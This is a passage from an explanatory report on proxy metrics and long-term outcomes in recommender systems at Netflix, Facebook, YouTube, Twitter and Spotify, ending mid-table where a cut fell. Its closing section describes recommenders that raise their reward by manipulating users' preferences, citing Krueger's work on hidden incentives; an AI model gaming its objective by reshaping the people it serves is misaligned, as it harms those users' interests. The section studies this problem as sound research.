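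Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, apply similar reasoning to the choice of proxy. The Google researchers define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its measured effect in a test and the true effect on the north star:

quality = true correlation ÷ √(1 + noise ÷ signal)

The true correlation is between a proxy's real effects and the north star's real effects across many experiments. Noise is the sampling variance in the test, and signal is how much the proxy's real effects vary between experiments. A proxy with a true correlation of 0.9 and eight times as much noise as signal has a quality of 0.9 ÷ 3, or 0.30. A more precise proxy, with a correlation of 0.5 and a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.44, has a quality of about 0.42. With ten times as many users, the noisy proxy's quality rises to 0.67 and the precise one's only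 to 0.49, so the better choice depends on the size of the test.

Chance differences between test groups can distort the measured correlation. If one group happens to contain more enthusiastic users, its clicks and retention will both look high, even if the change did nothing. Past experiments will then seem to show that clicks drive retention. Analysts can avoid this by randomly splitting each experiment's users into two halves and measuring the effect on clicks in one half and on retention in the other, since chance differences in one half don't carry over to the other.

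Tripuraneni and colleagues tried their method on 307 A/B tests from a large recommender system. They combined three proxies, with weights that depended on the size of each test. On tests not used in the fitting, the combination had a quality of 0.302, compared with 0.258 for the best single proxy and 0.279 for an older method with fixed weights. Both the correlations and the improvement are modest.

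*Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice of proxy metric as a trade-off between sensitivity (how often a measure shows a significant effect) and correlation with the later value of the north star metric. Across 70 measures and more than 300 experiments on a recommender system, more sensitive measures tended to have weaker correlations. A blend of measures is Pareto optimal if no other blend improves sensitivity or correlation without worsening the other. An algorithm can find these blends, but people still have to choose among them.

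Zito and colleagues tested their chosen blend on more than 500 experiments over the following six months. It showed a significant effect 8.5 times as often as the short-term north star, daily active users. The blend detected 72% of the significant changes in the later value of the north star, while the short-term north star detected about 41%. They found no case in this set where the blend pointed the wrong way, and in other analyses it did so in fewer than 1% of experiments. However, in the experiments they used to build the blend, the "long-term" value came from the last week of a 30-day test, so these results are limited evidence about slower effects.

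Chou studied a Netflix programme that aimed to increase plays, its north star metric, and used clicks as a proxy. Chou combined the two metrics into a single weighted score, using data from 15 tests with 50 arms. About 60% of the arms had a significant effect on clicks, but only about 25% had one on plays. Chou calculated the weights that would produce the largest total gain in plays if Netflix launched every arm with a significantly positive score.

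| Users in each group | Weight on clicks | Weight on plays |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 2 million | 100% | 0% |
| 5 million | 52% | 48% |
| 25 million | About 10% | About 90% |

By Chou's estimates, the blend did better than either measure alone at every test size in the data. A rule based only on clicks also beat one based only on plays, even at 25 million users, because plays were so noisy. In simulations, though, relying on the proxy alone became riskier as tests grew. Some changes raise the proxy without affecting the north star, and larger tests are more likely to show a significant effect on the proxy and lead to a pointless launch.

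The weights are only as good as the north star metric they were designed for. In this programme that metric was plays, which the recommender uses as a proxy for retention, itself a proxy for whether members enjoy the service. Giving plays 90% of the weight protects Netflix against misleading clicks, but not against a change that leads members to start more titles and enjoy them less.

Netflix has also put these methods into regular use. It built a new proxy from the results of past experiments and compared it with the old one on 123 earlier A/B tests, according to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025). The new proxy did better, and Netflix adopted it. By early 2025, the company had calculated it for 257 tests.

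### When teams aim at the forecast

To learn the weights from experiments alone, a company needs at least as many long experiments as there are measures in its index, and Sigerson and colleagues report that many companies have too few. The specialists at their workshop preferred experiments to ordinary records when they had a choice, because random assignment removes the influence of things like free time. But two companies reported that indices built from ordinary records usually led to the right launch decisions, even if the predicted effects were biased.

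The specialists also found that simple forecasts are hard to improve on. The short-term effect on a measure, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor, is often the best predictor of the long-term effect on that measure. This fits their view that effects rarely change sign. Microsoft could not find a single experiment in which a significant result in one direction later became significant in the other. The size of an effect is less stable. When Pinterest tested badges, which show users that something new is waiting, the increase in daily users shrank from 7% to 2.5%.

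Simple forecasts work less well for radically new products and for rare events such as holiday bookings, where most people in a short test won't buy anything. They are also unreliable where effects are most likely to change sign, as with content quality, pricing and aggressive monetization in games.

A more complex index might catch some of these cases, but the specialists were wary of indices that nobody can explain. If an index rises and a manager can't tell which measure caused it, the manager can't judge whether the rise is plausible. A manager who can see that the whole gain came from clicks can at least look for clickbait.

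The specialists generally agreed that an index works only for the kind of experiment that produced it, so one built from tests of notifications may mislead when a company changes its ranking. Teams can also break the link between the index and the long-term outcome themselves, especially once they know which measure decides their launches. If a team sends notifications every seven days to raise engagement at day 7, that engagement no longer predicts later outcomes as it did in past data, and the forecast for day 60 is too high.

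This kind of gaming also makes the blending weights wrong. In the earlier example, the direct estimate got a weight of only 0.2 because the proxy's structural variance had been 0.8 in past tests. If gaming raised the structural variance to 8, the direct estimate should get a weight of 0.67 with the same number of users. This calculation still understates the problem, because the formula assumes that structural errors are as likely to be negative as positive, but teams that chase a proxy push them upwards.

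Zito and colleagues recalculate their blend every five or six months, partly because the effects of new changes may differ from those of old ones. They also recommend keeping a holdout group of users who receive none of the changes launched because of the proxy. Suppose a company launches 20 changes, each forecast to raise retention by 0.05 points. If the gains add up, everyone else's retention should end up about one point above the holdout's. Some shortfall is normal, because choosing the changes with the highest forecasts favours those whose forecasts were too high. But if the difference is only 0.2 points, or shrinks with each new round of launches, the proxy probably no longer predicts retention well. Netflix periodically runs similar tests on a small fraction of its members to measure its long-term progress on personalisation.

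## Facebook and YouTube: adding quality signals, surveys and retention to engagement

Netflix's metrics help managers choose between two versions of a service. A social media feed also needs a score for every post, because it has to decide what to put at the top each time someone opens the app. *Better Feeds* (2025), a Knight-Georgetown Institute report by academics and people with industry experience, describes how platforms usually rank posts. The platform removes posts that break its rules, then runs a quick search to narrow the rest, which can number in the billions, to a set of candidates. It uses a formula to score each candidate for that user, and finally adjusts the order, for example to avoid showing several similar posts in a row.

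The traditional formula multiplies the predicted chance of each action by a weight and adds up the results. Using the points that Facebook assigned to three actions in early 2018, a simplified version would be:

score = 1 × chance of a like + 5 × chance of an emoji reaction + 30 × chance of a substantial comment

Here are two invented posts:

| Post | Like | Emoji reaction | Substantial comment | Score |
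|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 30% | 4% | 2% | 1.10 |
| A provocative headline | 5% | 8% | 5% | 1.95 |

The headline ranks first because comments have such a high weight. If all three actions had a weight of 1, the photo would score higher, 0.36 to 0.18.

Real ranking formulas often have hundreds of terms. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) drew on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms and found no consensus on how to calculate the weights that would keep the most users over the long run. As with a surrogate index, the obstacles are that there are too few long experiments and that ordinary records are biased.

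Even so, ranking by predicted engagement keeps people on a platform. When researchers gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, they spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over the next three months. Several platforms told the workshop that retention also fell in their own long experiments. On Facebook, the chronological feed raised the share of untrustworthy content by 70%, probably because the normal ranking also included measures of quality.

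### Facebook's score for "meaningful" interactions

In January 2018, Facebook announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) that its News Feed would prioritize posts that spark conversations and meaningful interactions between people. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for well-being than interacting with others. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook because of the change, but to find that time more valuable.

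Facebook also acted because its staff feared that users would eventually leave, according to internal documents described in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021). Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and people had been writing fewer posts of their own for years. Facebook was therefore willing to give up some viewing time for happier and more loyal users later, but the score it chose still counted immediate actions.

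On Facebook, a like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30. CNN Business reports that a comment was significant if it had at least five tokens, which are roughly words. Facebook could multiply the points by 0.5 if the people interacting were only members of the same group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers. A stranger's significant comment could still earn 9 points, as much as nine likes at the full rate. The rule measured length rather than tone, so a hostile comment could count as much as a kind one.

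By Facebook's own measures, the change mostly worked. In tests in August 2018, time spent fell as predicted, the decline in comments slowed, and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. The change had much less effect on how people felt. Cunningham and colleagues cite a test in which the new ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between those with the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months.

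Other surveys that summer found that many users thought their feeds had got worse. Both results can be right, because comparing users with a holdout group measures the ranking's effect on the people who receive it, while publishers write for both groups. If the new score leads publishers to write angrier posts, the holdout group sees those posts too, and the comparison misses some of the harm.

### How publishers and political parties responded

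Publishers changed what they posted. In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were now the ones that spread. According to Hagey and Horwitz, his example was a BuzzFeed list of remarks supposedly typical of white people. Users shared it 13,000 times and left 16,000 comments, many of which attacked BuzzFeed for publishing it or argued about race. Peretti had a commercial interest in the matter, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year.

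Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same thing. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had pushed the negative share of its posts from 50% to 80%. Parties in Spain said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The parties had a reason to blame the algorithm for their behaviour, but their accounts fit the adversarial form of Goodhart's law.

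Facebook's data scientists put much of the blame on reshares, which they found had unusually high levels of misinformation and violent content. Part of the score, called "downstream MSI" (for "meaningful social interactions"), raised a post's rank if the system predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. It could therefore promote a post because it might start arguments among people the user had never met, although the company had promised to favour friends and family.

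Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* that Facebook began counting each emoji reaction as five likes in 2017, reasoning that choosing an emoji showed a stronger response. In 2019 its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on posts containing political misinformation, low-quality news and false health claims. Zuckerberg had encouraged people to use the angry emoji to show dislike, but this led the system to show them more posts like the ones they disliked.

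Angry reactions were a small part of the total, however. An internal document from 2020 listed 429 million of them a week, compared with 11 billion "love" reactions and 63 billion likes. At five points each, angry reactions would have supplied less than 2% of the points from these three. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticised the Post for focusing on anger when all five new emojis got the extra weight. The harm came from where the angry reactions were concentrated, since a small share of all points can still decide which political posts reach the top.

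Some people gamed the score more directly. A comment consisting of "yes" or a single full stop counted as much as 15 likes until Facebook stopped counting one-character comments.

The scores also had no upper limit. An average post scored in the hundreds, but a few reached a billion. When Facebook's systems classified a post as harmful, they could halve its score, which was enough to move an ordinary post far down the feed. But half of a billion is still 500 million, so the highest-scoring posts stayed at the top, and the penalty didn't remove the rare, very large scores that make hard selection dangerous.

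### Which weights Facebook changed

Facebook cut the weight of every emoji reaction from five likes to four in 2018 and to one and a half in 2020. In September 2020 it cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and one internal document reported no effect on their activity.

Facebook's treatment of reshares was harder to change. In the spring of 2020 the company reduced the weight on downstream MSI for political and health posts, after tests showed that this limited false content. Staff then proposed extending the change to other subjects. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact", so corrections to MSI were judged partly by their effect on MSI.

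A Facebook planning document proposed extending the change from certain subjects to all posts in countries at risk of violence or unrest, because the software that recognised political posts missed many of them there. The staff planned to measure misinformation and inflammatory content, as well as MSI and the number of sessions.

In 2021 Facebook began removing the weight on predicted comments and shares for political posts. News publishers lost reach in the following years. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025), a study of posts from 40 American news organisations, attributes the decline to changes in the algorithm.

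Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone rejected the idea that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, citing research that showed some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. He was answering a broader charge than the one in the memos, which was that the score rewarded divisive posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to accepting the memos' charge. He said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that the company had a team to track and limit the damage.

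### When a month is too short

A platform can also add a quality score for each post, which is the same for every viewer. To build one for clickbait, a Facebook team labelled tens of thousands of headlines, according to the company's *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* (2016). The team looked for headlines that withheld information needed to understand the article or exaggerated what it said. The system then searched new headlines for phrases common in clickbait.

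Another score targets advert farms. MIT Technology Review's *How Facebook and Google fund global misinformation* (2021) describes operators who fill websites with mostly plagiarised articles, sign up for programmes that insert adverts in them, and post links to the articles on dozens of Facebook pages.

Suppose the feed in the earlier example subtracts from each post's score the probability that the post is clickbait. If that probability is 0.9 for the headline and zero for the photo, the headline's score drops from 1.95 to 1.05 and the photo comes first. The feed will get fewer comments in the short run.

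To measure the long-term effect of its quality scores, Facebook gave a random group of users a feed that used fewer of them. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. Most of the effect came from switching off the clickbait and advert-farm filters. After two years, the same users were less active than everyone else, so a one-month test would have made removing the filters look better than it was.

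YouTube found a similar pattern when it lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group still on the old ranking. Earlier, in 2012, YouTube had begun to rank videos by watch time as well as clicks, and it reported fewer clicks at first but better retention in the long run.

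Facebook's experiment with notifications took longer still. Sigerson and colleagues report that the company sent some people only the notifications it judged relevant. These people spent less time on Facebook at first, but more than the control group after a year. Perhaps people who get fewer pointless notifications are less likely to ignore the useful ones or turn off notifications altogether.

Instagram chose which notifications to drop by estimating how much each one would raise the chance of a visit. A model that predicts clicks will favour people who open the app often, including many who would have opened it anyway. If a notification raises one person's chance of visiting from 90% to 91% and another's from 20% to 30%, it has ten times the effect on the second person, even though the first is far more likely to visit. Meta (2022), which owns Instagram, reports that selecting notifications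 by this effect let it send substantially fewer, with no decline in engagement.

These experiments are good evidence that short tests can mislead, but they are poorly documented in public. Facebook's filter result comes from a leaked document and a journalist's book, YouTube's from an executive quoted in another book, and the notification result from a company blog. The summaries by Cunningham and Sigerson give no margins of error and don't state how far activity fell after two years. Industry specialists also regard such reversals as rare. The delays varied too much for any single test length to suit every case. A three-month test was long enough for YouTube's change but perhaps not for Facebook's.

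Companies can't easily avoid the wait by checking their existing records to see whether low-quality posts get more engagement. A feed that rewards both quality and engagement will show a low-quality post only if it is very engaging, so the two will appear to conflict among the posts people see, even if they are unrelated among all posts. Many workshop participants still believed the conflict was real and large, especially for political and health content, but an experiment that changes the weights is a more reliable test.

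### Asking people what they want to see

Surveys can reveal things that clicks do not. Someone who likes a photo of a singer at an awards ceremony may care about the singer, the ceremony or the dress. Facebook has asked people whether a post was worth their time or "good for the world", and YouTube asks viewers what they thought of a video. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop said they already used surveys about individual items.

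Platforms survey only a small fraction of views, so they use a model to predict how a particular person would rate a particular post. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between the predictions and the actual answers, which means the predictions explain about 4% of the variation. If the relationship is linear, a post with a predicted rating two standard deviations above average will typically get an actual rating only 0.4 standard deviations above average. Several platforms also found that the same model worked better for some users and subjects than for others.

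Surveys do have an advantage over other kinds of feedback, because a platform can put a question to a random sample of users, including people who rarely click on anything. A small share of users produces most likes and comments, and at most a few percent of users on most platforms change their ranking settings. When Meta let people hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid the numbers by default, 35% left them hidden.

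A platform can't make viewers answer a survey. Suppose half of a video's viewers like it, and 4% of them reply, compared with 1% of the other half. The results will show 80% approval, when the true figure is 50%. Surveying more viewers at random won't correct this, because those who like the video will still be more likely to reply.

The wording of a survey question also affects the answers. On a five-point scale, nearly everyone chooses 4 or 5, so YouTube once offered a scale that ran from "not good" through "very good" to "absolutely outstanding". People also answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make others angry. Platforms can therefore try different questions until one gets the answers they want. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of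 misinformation. Answers to a question chosen this way are weaker evidence that users independently agree with the company's judgement.

Predicted survey answers can still improve a feed. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted "worth your time" answers to rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but others did not. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this.

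### Ranking Twitter by what users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), an outside study of Twitter, compared engagement to what users said they wanted. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 US Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each participant, and the researchers gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see more like each one.

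The table gives the difference between Twitter's ranking and the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Effect of Twitter's ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
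| Readers' feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (all) | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (political only) | −0.18 |

Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets Twitter had chosen. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological selection, even though Twitter's own experiments had found that its ranking made people spend more time on the service. Milli and colleagues compared tweets from both feeds and showed that people's choice of accounts to follow did not fully explain the anger.

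They then built a third feed from the same tweets, about 20 for each person. A tweet scored 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and the ten highest-scoring tweets made up the feed. It contained less anger and less partisan content than Twitter's ranking, and readers felt happier.

However, nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. The new feed, which followed what readers said they wanted, showed less hostility towards their own side but about as much towards the other. Readers' feelings about the other side did not improve significantly. By contrast, earlier research on Facebook had found that ranking by stated preferences reduced the preference for one's own racial or religious group. Perhaps people's preference for their own political side is more deliberate.

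Many tweets had equal scores, and the first version ordered them at random. When Milli and colleagues instead broke ties by ranking less hostile tweets higher, hostile content fell sharply without an increase in tweets from the reader's own side. This required adding a value that users had not asked for, though it only affected the order of tweets that users rated equally.

The test was small and partly exploratory. Half of the tweets in each pool had been selected based on engagement, so polite tweets from the other side may have been scarce. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. But the test was unusually favourable to surveys in one respect, because the researchers had a real answer for every tweet. A platform would have to rely on predictions, which may correlate with real answers at only about 0.2.

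### Long-term value and habit

The Knight-Georgetown Institute wants platforms to optimise for "long-term user value", meaning outcomes that match people's considered, forward-looking preferences rather than their impulses. *Better Feeds* borrows an analogy about a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of crisps. The host takes this as a request for more and refills the bowl, although the guest had meant to eat more healthily.

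The institute would let each platform decide how to measure this value, but would require it to publish its method. Platforms would also have to disclose the data and weights in their ranking and the metrics they use to judge the teams that design it. They would offer every user at least one feed designed for long-term value, and make that the default for minors. They would continuously run holdouts of at least 12 months, publish the overall results and let an independent auditor check them. A test that long would probably have caught the slow reversals on YouTube and in Facebook's notifications.

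Disclosure could also help people game the ranking, and Facebook has given this as a reason for keeping its formula secret. The institute proposes that platforms report only which quarter of the range each weight falls into. This is mainly meant to protect trade secrets, but it would also partly address gaming. Publishers would still learn which actions count most, though Facebook's experience suggests they work this out anyway.

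A harder problem is that the institute accepts daily use as one possible measure of long-term value, and lists long-term retention among the "clear" signals of what people want. Jonathan Stray, one of Cunningham's co-authors, told Tech Policy Press that someone who returns to a product for months or years is probably getting something out of it. But people also return out of habit, or because their friends are there, so high retention doesn't prove that they benefit. The same doubt applies to return visits to a chatbot.

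The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) recommends outside surveys of regret and loss of self-control as a check. In a 2024 Harris Poll, almost half of Generation Z users reportedly wished that TikTok, X and Snapchat had never been invented, while far fewer felt that way about YouTube or Netflix. Such a poll can show that many people keep using a service they regret, which retention data alone can't show.

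Finding out which ranking change causes the regret is much harder. Cunningham and colleagues report that even large changes usually move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. A platform would need about 157,000 answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.01 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. If 2% of people respond, it would have to ask nearly eight million people per group.

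## Spotify: training a recommender on outcomes that arrive weeks later

Facebook and YouTube used long experiments to decide which version of a ranking to keep, but the formulas that ranked individual posts still relied mostly on predictions of immediate reactions. A company can instead train the recommender itself on delayed outcomes, so that they influence every recommendation, as Spotify does for podcasts. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2024) describes Spotify's system, which helps choose podcasts for hundreds of millions of people.

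### Delay and credit

The first obstacle is delay. To learn whether people who try a podcast today will still be listening in two months, Spotify has to wait two months, and many new shows will have appeared by then.

It is also hard to tell which recommendation led to a habit. Suppose someone discovers a podcast through a banner on the home screen, sees it again in a playlist and in search results, and is listening every week by the second month. The banner may have mattered only because the later reminders followed. Different teams at Spotify run the home screen, search and playlists, and each has usually tuned its own part for immediate results.

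A single recommendation has a tiny effect on how much a person listens over the next 60 days compared with everything else that influences their listening, so the effect is hard to measure even if Spotify varies its recommendations at random. Maystre and colleagues compare the task to measuring how one unhealthy meal affects a person's lifelong health. They tried to measure the difference between two recommendation methods that they knew to differ in their long-term results. Even with 2.56 million users, they couldn't tell from total podcast listening over 60 days which method was better. The standard error was more than 350 times that of the estimation method Spotify eventually used. Standard error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so matching that precision would take more than 120,000 times as much data.

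### Modelling a habit with one show

Maystre and colleagues made the problem manageable by estimating how a recommendation affects a person's relationship with the recommended show and ignoring the rest of that person's listening. They hypothesize that recommendations satisfy people in the long run largely by helping them form habits with particular shows.

The system describes each user by their general tastes, which change slowly, and by current circumstances such as the time of day. It also records how recently and how often the person has listened to each show. A "stickiness" model uses the tastes and the listening record to predict how many days the person will spend with the show in future. The value of a recommendation is then:

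(chance of listening today with the recommendation − chance without it) × (1 + future listening days after a listen today − future listening days without one)

The first bracket excludes plays that would have happened anyway out of habit. If a regular listener has an 80% chance of playing a news podcast when it is on the banner and a 78% chance when it isn't, the banner adds only two percentage points.

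When a show is new to someone, the chance that they would have found it that day without help is close to zero, so the formula becomes much simpler:

score = chance of trying the show × (1 + expected return days)

Suppose a person has a 10% chance of trying a comedy podcast and would return to it on two days. The same person has a 6% chance of trying a history podcast but would return to it on seven days. The scores are 0.10 × 3 = 0.30 for the comedy podcast and 0.06 × 8 = 0.48 for the history podcast, so this recommender picks the history podcast. A recommender trained on immediate listening would pick the comedy podcast.

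Spotify already had a good model of the chance that someone would try a show. To predict return days, the researchers looked at people who had discovered each show anywhere on Spotify at least 60 days earlier, and counted the days on which they came back to it. They then fitted weights for each show to predict these counts from people's tastes.

One strong assumption behind this approach is that recommending a show doesn't affect other listening. Maystre and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic, since a good recommendation can displace other shows or lead people to them, and a bad one can make someone close the app. They also assume surrogacy, meaning that someone who finds a show through a banner will later behave like a similar person who found it by searching.

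The theoretical model also assumes that people leave Spotify at a fixed rate, whatever it recommends, and this simplification matters more for what the system optimises. The long-term outcome is therefore repeated listening to a show, not retention. If an irritating recommendation leads someone to cancel, the formula doesn't count the loss.

### What happened in the live tests

The first test lasted a week and covered 12 markets. Each person saw one podcast on the home-screen banner, from the 3 to 74 shows that editors had chosen for that market. Each person in the control group got the show they were most likely to try, while those in another group got the show with the highest long-term score. Spotify then followed everyone for 60 days.

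For about 37% of people, all the methods in the test chose the same show. Among the rest, the long-term method led to fewer first listens, but people listened to the recommended show for 81% more minutes over 60 days and played it on 32% more days. Median listening time also rose by more than 80%, so the gain did not come from just a few enthusiasts. The predicted number of return days closely matched the actual number, which supports the assumption that how people find a show doesn't affect how often they return to it.

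The 81% covers only listening to the recommended show. A second test measured total podcast listening. For nine weeks, Spotify changed the order of a row of suggested podcasts near the top of the home screen, drawing on tens of thousands of eligible shows. In the eighth week, people with the long-term ranking listened to 1.7% more podcast minutes than people with the short-term ranking. The number of people who made a lasting discovery rose by 5.4%. A discovery counted as lasting if the person listened to the new show for at least two hours, over at least three days, in the first six weeks.

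A gain of 1.7% is large for a change to one row of one screen, and it took many weeks to build up. It also suggests that the new habits did not simply replace listening to other podcasts. These figures cover only podcasts, though, so the habits may have replaced some music listening.

Maystre and colleagues have less evidence for recommending shows that people already know. Their analysis of past data suggests that a reminder often helps most when someone has drifted away from a show, since a regular listener would probably have played it anyway. They had not tested this in a live experiment.

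### Learning about a new show within days

The system needed 60 days of data after people discovered a show, so it couldn't tell which new releases would keep people listening and had to give them a generic score. *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to learn from each day's listening as it arrives. An expanded version (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) adds a mathematical guarantee and a live test.

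The name comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. Each pull provides both money and information, so the gambler has to balance playing the best machine so far against trying the others. Here the machines are new podcasts, and the payout is the number of days, out of the next 59, on which a listener returns.

The method starts with 200 older shows whose full records are available. From these it estimates how many people usually return on each day, how much shows differ, and how strongly early listening predicts later listening. This gives every new show a starting estimate and a measure of uncertainty. As people try the show, the system records whether each person comes back on each day and uses Bayes' rule to update the estimate and its uncertainty.

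This simplified update uses invented numbers and treats the first week as a single measurement. Suppose people returned to the average older show on 4 days in total, with a variance between shows of 4 (standard deviation 2 days). In the first week, the average was 1 day and the variance between shows was 0.25. The covariance between first-week and total return days, which measures how far they rise and fall together, was 0.8.

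Ten people try a new show and return on an average of 1.5 days in the first week. Because individuals vary a lot, this average has a noise variance of 0.25.

weight on the surprise = 0.8 ÷ (0.25 + 0.25) = 1.6

new estimate = 4 + 1.6 × (1.5 − 1) = 4.8 days

new variance = 4 − 1.6 × 0.8 = 2.72

The estimate rises from 4 days to 4.8, and the standard deviation falls from 2 to about 1.65. If 100 people had produced the same average, the noise variance would be 0.025, the estimate would rise to about 5.5, and the standard deviation would fall to about 1.3. The real method does the same calculation with 59 separate days, and can combine data from a listener who started yesterday with data from one who started a month ago.

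The recommender then chooses a show by Thompson sampling, which draws a random value for each show from its range of plausible values and recommends the show with the highest draw. Always choosing the highest estimate could mean giving up on a good show after an unlucky start. Suppose the new show competes with one that has an estimate of 5.2 days and a standard deviation of 0.5. The new show will have the higher draw about 41% of the time, despite its lower estimate, because so little is known about it. If more data leave its estimate at 4.8 days but reduce its standard deviation to 0.3, that share will fall to about 25%.

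McDonald and colleagues tested the method in simulations that used real listening records for 200 other podcasts. They compared it with an algorithm that waited for the full outcome, one that used only whether people returned on the second day, and an unrealistic ideal that received the full outcome immediately. All four used Thompson sampling, so only the feedback differed.

The algorithm that waited had almost no data to learn from for the first 60 days. The second-day algorithm did about as well as the new method for a month, but then stopped improving because it had settled on shows that brought people back the next day but were not the best over two months. The new method kept improving and came closer to the ideal than either. In a later simulation, where a new show replaced an old one every day, the new method lost less than half as much listening as the other two realistic methods,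 measured against always picking the best show.

Early listening was so useful because a show's quality becomes clear quickly. With enough listeners, the first eight days would account for half of the variation in stickiness between shows, and the first month for 95%. Zhang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the algorithm's expected loss from choosing the wrong shows. Roughly speaking, if early listening halves the uncertainty about each show, measured as a standard deviation, this limit halves too.

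The advantage depends heavily on the older shows. When the researchers replaced what the algorithm had learned from those shows with an uninformative starting point, it did about as badly as the one that waited. The method would therefore go wrong if new shows stopped behaving like old ones. For instance, publishers who learned that listeners returning early improves a show's ranking could release a burst of short episodes in the first two weeks, and the system would overestimate how many people would still be listening in the second month.

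Spotify's live test ran for two months on hundreds of millions of users. The control group had the earlier system, which waited 60 days to judge a show, while the other group had a system that updated its estimates as listening data arrived. Both groups saw recently released shows about equally often, but the second group's recommendations of these shows led to nearly 30% more discoveries per showing and over 50% more listening time in the following 60 days. Across all shows, listening time per showing rose by more than 10%, although discoveries fell slightly.

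The live version ranked shows by their best estimates instead of using Thompson sampling. Because it did not deliberately explore, the test supports the faster predictions but not the exploration. The test also had no group that relied on second-day returns alone, so the evidence against this proxy comes only from the simulations.

### Filling in the missing feedback

Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024) describe a second design, used at Netflix, in *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*. They consider training on retention alone impractical, and instead reward each recommendation based on whether the member played, finished and liked the title. Some of this feedback takes weeks to arrive, and some never does, because many members finish a series without rating it. If Netflix waited for the feedback, its recommender would be out of date and especially poor at suggesting new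 titles.

A separate model therefore predicts the missing feedback from what the member has done so far. Suppose a play is worth 1 point and finishing a series is worth another 3. A member watches two episodes on the first evening, and the model predicts a 60% chance that they will finish the series. The estimated reward is 1 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.8 points, and the recommender can learn from it the next day. The prediction improves as the member watches more.

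This solves the delay, but the reward is still a proxy. Pan and colleagues report that technically better models often do no better, and sometimes do worse, on long-term satisfaction in A/B tests. They attribute this to rewards that don't fully match what members value. When this happens, the team adjusts the reward and tests again.

Recent work on search in short-video apps makes a similar compromise. *SaFRO* (2026) describes retention as a better sign of satisfaction than clicks, but too noisy and delayed to use directly. It instead trains a reward model on behavioural signs of satisfaction, and gives no reward when someone has to rephrase a search. This avoids the problem with Bing's query counts, which made repeated searches look like success.

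### The incentive to change the user

A longer horizon also creates a new way to score well, because a recommender that earns its reward over months can raise it by changing what people like instead of finding what they already like.

Suppose a person listens to a varied mix of podcasts for an hour a day. If the service switches to angry political shows, they listen for only 0.8 hours a day at first, but after ten days they are hooked and listen for 1.5. Over the first ten days, the varied mix gets 10 hours of listening and the political shows get 8, but over 60 days the totals are 60 and 83. Any system that counts more than 14 days of listening would favour the political shows, even if nobody intended this and the system has no concept of persuasion. Measuring delayed outcomes helps against clickbait because disappointed people leave, but it doesn't help here because the person stays and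 listens more.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, 2020) analyses the general problem of a system whose behaviour changes the data it receives. In the paper's simulated recommender, the data are the users, and the shift is a change in who they are. Designers want the system to perform better by predicting users more accurately, but it could also do so by making them easier to satisfy. This incentive can stay hidden until a change in the algorithm or training procedure lets the system exploit it, even though the stated goal is the same. Krueger proposes controlling such incentives directly, which could discourage all strategies that rely on manipulating preferences without anyone having to list them.

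*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) uses simulated users to compare a recommender trained only for engagement with one that is also penalized for shifting users' preferences. It scores the recommendations against three versions of what the users want, and the results depend on which version is used.

| Preferences used for scoring | Engagement only | With penalty |
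|---|---|---|
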